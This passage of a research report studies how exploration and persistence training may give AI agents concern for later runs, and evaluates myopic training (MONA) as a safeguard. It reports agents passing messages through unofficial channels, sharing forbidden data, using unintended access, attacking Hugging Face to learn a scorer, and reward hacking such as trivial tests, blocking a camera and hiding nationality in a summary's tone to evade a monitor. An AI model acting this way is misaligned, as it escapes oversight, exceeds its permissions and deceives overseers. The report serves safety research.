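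OpenAI investigated how training produced this behaviour, which METR did not. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other skills. During some of its training, agents could launch helpers and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the model generalized from using this tool to communicating through unofficial channels.

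OpenAI traces the channels to notes that agents wrote during training as external memory or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, realized that other agents were present, and began leaving messages in the same places. In May 2026, for example, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the use of these channels.

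Asking for help and reading messages can both raise an agent's reward within its own run, so ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen them. Answering another agent's request, however, uses up actions and benefits the other agent. OpenAI's illustration of a typical message suggests one way training could strengthen answering too. The agent offers the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. If a reply comes back in time, training reinforces the whole message, including the offer.

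Official collaboration is a more direct way for agents to learn to help each other. If several agents share a single reward, they are part of the same episode, so an agent that helps a teammate is still acting within the horizon it was trained on. If it later treats strangers on a message board as teammates, it may only be misjudging who shares its reward.

OpenAI measured unauthorized communication over part of the model's training. The overall rate stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. This fits the claim that training reinforced sharing, but the model might also have had more to share as it became more capable. The trend alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

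Training also rewarded exploration within single runs. OpenAI describes an agent that had to set the time on a social media post but had no way to do so through its interface. The agent searched its environment widely, found that it had more access than intended and used that access to change the time, for which it received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such probing increased during training. Agents can therefore develop a habit of searching for unexpected routes without being credited for rewards in later attempts, as some of the simpler agents did.

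| Case | Cost in its own run | Payoff in the same run? | Prompt or set-up | Training history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's notes to future instances | Probably small | No, if only later instances read them | System prompts invited such reasoning | Possible imitation of published transcripts |
| Passing research notes to a newcomer | Small | Yes, the sender still gained from the board | The newcomer asked for them | Collaboration and persistence |
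| Joining the attack on Hugging Face | Time and effort | Yes, if it revealed how to pass | An impossible task, and requests from other agents | Collaboration and persistence |
| Risking a run to inform others | Possibly the whole task, but often little in the agent's own estimate | Sometimes, if the experiment worked | Requests and pressure from other agents | Collaboration and persistence |
| Sending a message after submission | A risk of failing the task | No | Some volunteered, and others responded to recruiters | Collaboration and persistence |

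All five cases show that frontier models can act in ways that help other runs, but none is evidence that exploration training was the cause. OpenAI's records do contain evidence about the cause, but it suggests collaboration between agents and rewards for probing within a run. OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents, none of which requires a score that covers several attempts at the same task.

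OpenAI also ran the agents without its products' system prompts and safeguards. It later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. That test didn't measure whether models would help other agents, but it is a reason not to assume that deployed assistants would behave as the agents did in July.

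### Agents that stop exploring too soon

Several models from 2025 did not explore enough to do well on their own tasks. If they had a general tendency to invest in the future, they should have done at least that. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five of them problems in which they had to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one, the agent moves around a grid and works out what five symbols do to its score and energy. In another, it enters sequences of letters and infers the five rules that transform them. The third is a genetics laboratory for an alien organism with three sets of genes.

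The agents either could experiment as much as they liked before submitting their conclusions or had to take a fixed number of steps, 50 for the first two problems and 25 for the third. The table gives the average number of times each agent used a tool, counting notes and calculations as well as experiments.

| Model | Grid, fixed | Grid, free | Sequences, fixed | Sequences, free | Genetics, fixed | Genetics, free |
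|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 88 | 91 | 54 | 18 | 88 | 133 |
| Kimi K2 | 85 | 63 | 67 | 18 | 54 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 110 | 93 | 22 | 71 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 72 | 85 | 23 | 69 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89 | 138 | 99 | 25 | 66 | 17 |

On the sequence problem, every model made at least two thirds fewer tool calls when it could choose for itself, but on the grid, three of the five made more. GLM-4.5's figure of 88 in the genetics laboratory matches its grid figure to two decimal places and may be a copying error.

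Stopping early did not always lower scores. Qwen's score on the sequence problem fell by 6.44 points, and Luo and colleagues suggest that it was overconfident or gave up. But DeepSeek-V3 did marginally better in the genetics laboratory with 12 tool calls than with 71. Gemini gained about 4 points on the grid and in the laboratory when it was free to choose, though it made fewer tool calls in both. Luo and colleagues infer from the gains that the fixed limits had allowed too little exploration, but Gemini could have run more experiments with fewer calls only by cutting back on notes and calculations. More steps also mean a longer record to keep track of, and Luo and colleagues found that simply allowing more steps overloaded the models' context.

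The benchmark scored only the final submission, so an agent could run another experiment without giving up any reward, and any benefit would have come within the same episode. Under that scoring, an agent that stopped early can't have been choosing present reward over later reward. It may have judged poorly what remained to be learned, or had a habit of finishing near the lengths that earned reward in training. How thoroughly a model explores within an episode therefore doesn't show whether it takes later sessions into account.

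Newer systems haven't entirely overcome the problem. Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey lists declaring unfinished work complete as a typical failure of agents on long tasks, although the research it covers goes back to 2024 and includes much older models.

The agents in the July incident had the opposite problem. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up on a task, even an impossible one, and that those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the message board. Persistence training can evidently produce agents that keep searching long after a person would have stopped. Searching longer also gave the July agents more chances to find other agents, so their contact with other runs may have been partly a by-product of their persistence.

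## What this means for short-horizon oversight

Scoring a whole trial rewards any early action that raises later reward, whether or not anyone understands how. Developers who want a model to explore, but not to learn schemes that nobody has checked, could instead reward an early action for how useful it looks at the time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed such a method, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

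MONA reinforces each action with its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later outcomes are never part of the update. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers, describes approval as a person's sense of whether an action is generally good, but the overseer can also be another model or a hand-written rule. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say in a blog post about the work that the aim is agents whose long-term plans follow strategies people can predict.

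### What the objective rewards

A MONA agent chooses its action by

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\big(r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the situation at step *i*, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the expected sum of all later rewards in place of $r^A$. To train a language model with MONA, developers collect an episode as usual, cut it into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run the normal policy-gradient update on the pieces.

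Approval can take a lot of work to produce. Farquhar and colleagues suggest basing it on prediction markets or even whole research projects. But the approval has to be a forecast, so the overseer can't wait to see what the action leads to.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of them enough by itself. Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper shows why the method removes the incentive for this. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling it. This requires that the agent's action affect the thing and that the thing affect a reward that counts toward the score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later state and reward meets both conditions, whereas in MONA only the state that the action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval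 do.

An agent that maximizes the MONA objective therefore gains nothing by setting up a later reward. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is taking now. The theorem describes only the objective, and a network trained on that objective may have learned to pursue something else.

### Writing tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a two-step coding task. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The score for the code depended mainly on how many of Gemini's own tests it passed. The researchers had told Gemini to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve.

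Both training methods used the same scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced the writing of the tests with the scores for both the tests and the code, while MONA used only the score for the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test and repeat it ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, its test used a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. Later it switched to code that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the agents never saw. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

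Easy tests are a form of influence, because they raise the later score without giving the agent any information. MONA removes the credit for influence, but also the credit for information. If writing thorough tests had helped the agent understand the problem, the update would have rewarded that benefit only if the score for the tests already reflected it.

The method also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. On the second turn, the agent could still write code that recognizes each expected test and returns the stored answer.

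### How behaviour changes with the horizon

Farquhar and colleagues varied the *optimization horizon*, which this report calls the trained horizon, in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The designers want the agent to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. But it can earn 2 points by blocking the camera with one of the two boxes and then pushing both in.

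Forty extra steps would lose only 0.4 points, so the second box is worth almost any detour that fits into the episode. An agent whose horizon covers the whole detour learns to block the camera. An agent with a one-step horizon has to rely on approval, which Farquhar and colleagues took from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended. When the approval was accurate, this agent learned to push in one box and stop.

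*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data released with the original work, which used each method to train a neural network. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which it performed strongly without hacking. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent hacked only at longer horizons. Outside a toy world, developers wouldn't know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to guess how long a horizon is safe.

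Exploration training lengthens the horizon from one attempt to a whole trial, and longer horizons led to hacking here. The relationship between horizon length and hacking isn't strict, though. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

Training with a longer horizon can also fail to teach the longer plan. Farquhar and colleagues reported an inconclusive experiment in which two agents met in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to have the higher price limit in half of them. They expected training on the whole series to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents tried various ways of signalling their limits, and their rewards jumped when they did. But they settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, which credited one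 auction at a time. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up. Good behaviour from a myopically trained agent is therefore good evidence for the method only if an agent trained in the same set-up with a long horizon learns the bad behaviour.

### Approval for information

None of these experiments involved exploration across attempts, but the two-option problem shows how MONA would handle it. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives either 1 every time, with probability 0.4, or 0 every time. If one more attempt follows, learning which kind of B it is adds 0.2 to the expected reward on that attempt. If the overseer adds 0.2 as approval for trying B, B is worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 to the model, compared with 0.5 for A. On the last attempt the approval is zero, so B is worth 0.4 and the model chooses A.

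Training on the whole trial would lead to the same choices, but here the overseer decides how much the future counts. Approval of 0.05 would stop the exploration, because B would then be worth only 0.45. Approval of 0.2 on the last attempt would teach the model to give up reward for information it can never use. If the overseer thinks the finding would help the next user, the model can learn to give up its own reward for that user, even though no update includes reward from after the trial.

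In principle, MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of continuing optimally from the next state, MONA produces an optimal policy for the original task. In exploration training, that value is the second term of the Bayes-adaptive formula, the expected reward from the remaining attempts given what the model will then believe. For an imperfect overseer, they prove the weaker result that if the approval reflects how well a particular expert would continue, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert.

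Approval could even avoid a problem with whole-trial scoring. A partly trained model that seldom acts on what it finds gets no benefit from trying B, so whole-trial scoring teaches it to stop. An overseer can give trying B an approval of 0.2 from the start, on the assumption that the model will learn to use the result. The model then keeps trying B, and the immediate reward on the second attempt teaches it how to use what it found.

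For a language model playing MineSweeper over three attempts, a natural version would use ordinary credit within each attempt and approval between attempts. In the formula that Jiang and colleagues use for LaMer, the sum over later episodes would give way to a single number:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + r^A.$$

The overseer would read the record of the attempt and judge how useful it is likely to be for the next one. This resembles the intermediate versions of MONA that Farquhar and colleagues describe, which use real reward for a few steps and approval after that. Hacks that fit within one attempt would still earn reward.

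### When approval depends on what happened

The overseer's forecast could come from a trial run. After the model's first attempt, developers could give a record of it to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy play the second attempt, and use the copy's score as the approval. That would measure the value of the information, so no one would have to estimate it.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this construction on a different task, and the hack reappeared. An agent first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

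Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, so the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent didn't use nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without it.

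The researchers then replaced the approval for the summary with the result of a frozen model's loan decision. Because this model never changed, it couldn't coordinate with the agent. But it responded to a gloomy summary as a person might, and the agent learned to use that response. As before, changing the nationality changed the decisions.

A trial run of the second attempt would be open to the same problem, because it would reward a record that helps the frozen copy fool the scorer as much as one that helps it learn the task. LaMer's own training goes further, because it rewards a written reflection with the model's real score on the next attempt.

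Approval given right after an action can still depend on the outcome. Suppose the overseer waits to see whether B is good, then gives approval of 0.5 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The average approval is still 0.2, and this is harmless in the two-option problem because the model can't affect whether B is good. In a real task, though, the model may be able to affect how a discovery looks. If the overseer approves the experiment before seeing the result, the model has less reason to make its findings look impressive.

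Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of setting approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. In a slightly looser version, which the researchers expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. At the other end of the ranking, an overseer who watches the whole episode and then bases approval on the outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

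### What the overseer cannot foresee

An overseer who doesn't see why an experiment is informative won't approve it. In Wang and colleagues' bandit, one low-reward arm reveals which other arm gives the most reward. An overseer who doesn't know this sees the agent give up reward on its first pull for no apparent reason. MONA would then train the agent to search the other arms directly, which earns little more than half as much as the strategy learned by training on total reward.

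An overseer who misjudges the odds can cause the same loss. In the two-option problem, trying B is worthwhile for the model only if the overseer's approval exceeds 0.1. An overseer who calculates the value of information correctly, but believes B has only a 15% chance of being good, would give it an approval of 0.075. The model would then never explore, even though B is good 40% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, accept this drawback. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The agent could explain its plan before the overseer decides, but they note that this makes it easier for the agent to talk the overseer into approving something bad. Relying on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, has a similar problem. Traders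 might notice that a loan summary hints at nationality and predict a high score for it, without telling the overseer that the score would come from a hack.

Heath's follow-up gives early evidence about replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one. He trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action in Camera Dropbox would lead to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack, so the result may show only that the agent had learned very little.

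Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, because developers could still notice and correct most hacks. That judgement is harder to rely on now, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following year, partly to find out how a scorer worked.

### Objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a sceptic of the approach, set out the main objections in 2020. His most practical objection is that it makes the overseer's job harder. An ordinary overseer only has to recognize a good outcome, and training works out which actions led to it, whereas a myopic overseer has to predict the value of each action in advance. AlphaGo's overseer would have had to understand its moves before it could learn them, which Ngo thought could have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

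Ngo also argued that myopic training doesn't make a model think myopically. Any approval function *M* has a matching reward function that makes the same choices optimal over the long run:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

In the two-option problem with no discounting, an ideal overseer values B at 1.1 and A at 1.0 when two attempts remain, counting both attempts. The best available value on the last attempt averages 0.7 after B and 0.5 after A. Subtracting these from the overseer's values gives the original rewards, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for A. A model could therefore earn approval by doing the same far-sighted calculation that would earn it reward over a whole trial.

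Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed with this but defended myopic training on other grounds. He argued that a small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan score highest, while a small mistake in approval probably can't, because people don't approve steps that look catastrophic. A boat-racing program, for example, learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each turn wouldn't have approved. Judging steps can be difficult, and Shah hoped that overseers could use AI assistance to stay ahead of the agent they train.

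Ngo doubted that an overseer could be good enough to train a strong agent and still be safe from manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and spreads propaganda for AI across the book. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and may find the propaganda persuasive. If the overseer can't imagine the book in that much detail, it also can't reward other plans whose details matter, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before assembly.

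Shah and Ngo also disagreed about letting the overseer see the full episode before approving each action. Shah at first thought this could make the overseer's task easier. Ngo replied that if the episode ends by deceiving the overseer, the overseer will approve every step towards the deception. The loan experiment later showed a related failure, and MONA rules out approval based on seeing the full episode.

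The test-writing experiment supports Shah's side, since the same imperfect scores led to hacking under one form of credit but not the other. But it doesn't address Ngo's main worry. He expected myopic training to either fall behind or become unsafe when an overseer has to forecast long, unfamiliar plans, which short programming problems don't require.

For exploration, the equivalence matters most when approval is accurate, because the overseer then teaches the model to value information just as whole-trial scoring does. The two methods differ when the overseer's forecast doesn't match the outcome. MONA gives no credit for a trick or a discovery that the overseer didn't foresee.

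### Would a far-sighted disposition survive?

Developers may use exploration training to make a model capable, then myopic training to make it safer. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee a policy free of them. A model may pursue a hack that its training never encouraged, or take the first step of one by accident because that step also scores well in the short run.

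*Open Problems in Myopia*, which Evan Hubinger co-wrote, describes the kind of agent developers would like to end up with. This agent copies a person and gives no weight to the future, so it would never copy badly now to make its later copying easier. Whether later myopic training produces such an agent depends on whether a willingness to give up present reward for future payoff, learned earlier, ever lowers the agent's score during that training.

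Suppose the model has already learned to explore in the two-option problem, through any of the three dispositions that could explain it. The table shows how myopic training would affect its tendency to try B. The last row assumes that the model can pass its finding to five later copies, and that the model with open-ended concern values their reward enough to do so.

| Situation in the later training | Calculation | Habit of exploring | Open-ended concern |
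|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt to follow, approval of 0.2 | Strengthened | Strengthened | Strengthened |
| One attempt to follow, no approval | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Last attempt, nothing carries over | Unaffected | Weakened | Unaffected |
| Last attempt, findings can reach later copies, no approval | Unaffected | Weakened | Weakened |

Well-judged approval reinforces exploration whatever motive produced it, so training can't use it to select a short-sighted motive. Withholding approval discourages exploration in all three models, but it doesn't determine what they learn instead. A model that calculates could learn that later attempts no longer count, or it could learn to avoid B. Only the setup in the last row specifically discourages open-ended concern, and it requires developers to build a route to later copies that they would normally want to close. Even then, a model that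 understands its training could take A to protect its goal.

Training is also slow to remove a behavior that the model nearly always shows. With a basic policy gradient, a step size of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, it takes about 130 average updates to reduce how often the model tries B from 90% to 50%. Starting from 99%, it takes about 1,100, and from 99.9%, about 10,000.

In one experiment that bears on the order of training, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA in Camera Dropbox from a policy that always hacked. The policy unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch, with similar results in all three runs. This is faster than expected from the calculation above. The reason may be that the published settings, as Heath lists them, include a bonus for varied actions, which would keep the agent trying alternatives.

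The result shows that myopic training can remove a far-sighted strategy that loses approval every time the agent uses it. But the hack took place within one episode, and the agent could not affect later ones. So the experiment provides little evidence about whether myopic training would remove a concern for later episodes that the model never had a chance to act on during training.

The loan task shows how an older disposition can survive later training. In one ordinary reinforcement learning run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid nationality in the tone of the summary instead of mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, and so rarely tried. Similarly, myopic training can't penalize a model for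 leaving notes for a later copy if the model never leaves one during that training.

If the later myopic training used single questions, the model would never get a second attempt, so any effect on its exploration would have to come from generalization. If the myopic training came first instead, exploration training would then reward giving up early reward whenever that increases total reward within a trial, and could undo what the myopic stage had taught.

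To test this directly, researchers could continue training three copies of a model that had learned to explore over several attempts. The first would get myopic training on the same games without approval, the second would get the same training with approval for gaining information, and the third would get myopic training on unrelated single-attempt tasks. Each copy would then play games with an unfamiliar number of attempts, and in some of them it could give up a little reward to help a later copy. If the first copy stopped exploring but still gave up reward for later copies, the myopic training would have changed how it played without removing its tendency to give up present reward for future payoff.

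### Comparing the safeguards

Approving actions for the information they provide is one of several ways to get a model to explore without giving it a wider concern for the future. The other methods change the trials, the model's memory or the tests, and developers can combine them.

| Safeguard | What it can do | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known endings | Discourage exploring out of habit | Varied trial lengths, and a model that can follow the count | Small networks adjusted to the number of choices left |
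| Cleared memory | Close routes to later tasks and users | Lost continuity between sessions | Indirect: agents used routes their developers hadn't noticed |
| Shorter trials | Reduce the reach of rewarded schemes | Less exploration and fewer recoveries | Camera Dropbox, in a toy setting |
| Approval for information | Stop rewarding gains the overseer didn't foresee | Overseer effort and missed discoveries | Prevented hacks in three tasks, none about exploration across attempts |
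| Final-attempt tests | Reveal exploration that can no longer pay | Many controlled runs | No test yet on a language model trained over several attempts |

Stating the number of attempts is easy, but it helps only if some training trials end early enough for exploration to reduce reward. The evidence that a model can learn from this comes from recurrent networks that Binz and Schulz trained on games with one or six choices left. Small language models may not follow the count, since the 4-billion-parameter model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested often chose money that would arrive after a deadline. If a model does learn to track the ending, and was polite or careful only because this led to later reward, it might stop on the last attempt, when good behaviour can no longer bring later reward.

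Developers can clear memory between trials without harming exploration within a trial, but clearing it between attempts in the same trial would remove the benefit of exploring. In deployment, clearing memory between sessions makes an assistant forget what a returning user told it. It also limits only what the model can do, and doesn't remove any concern the model has for later sessions. The agents in the July 2026 incident found a shared software store when their developers believed they were isolated, so a model may still have other ways to carry information between sessions after its official memory is cleared.

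Ending trials after two attempts instead of three would measurably lower success rates. The third attempt added about 4 points to LaMer's success rate on Sokoban, 8 on MineSweeper and 5 on Webshop, though a model trained for two attempts might recover some of that. The model would also explore less, because with fewer attempts left, an unknown option needs better odds to be worth trying. The safety gain is less certain, because some harmful behaviour needs very little time. Williams and colleagues found manipulation in conversations of one or two turns.

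Approval is the only one of these that can reward exploration while withholding credit from a scheme the overseer doesn't understand. It takes the most work, and its best results come from nearly perfect approval or very simple tasks. It may also carry the risk that Carlsmith sees in longer episodes, since it too teaches a model to plan ahead. He asks whether developers need to train models towards long-term goals at all.

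Tests on the final attempt can show whether another safeguard has worked, but they don't change the model. They can't reveal open-ended concern unless the findings can be used in a later task. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. If a model tries B on 5% of its last attempts, there is about a one in twenty chance that B never appears in 60 runs.

Developers should also keep these tests out of training. Once training rewards a model for choosing A on the test's last attempt, developers can no longer infer from that choice what the model would do on a last attempt that looks different.
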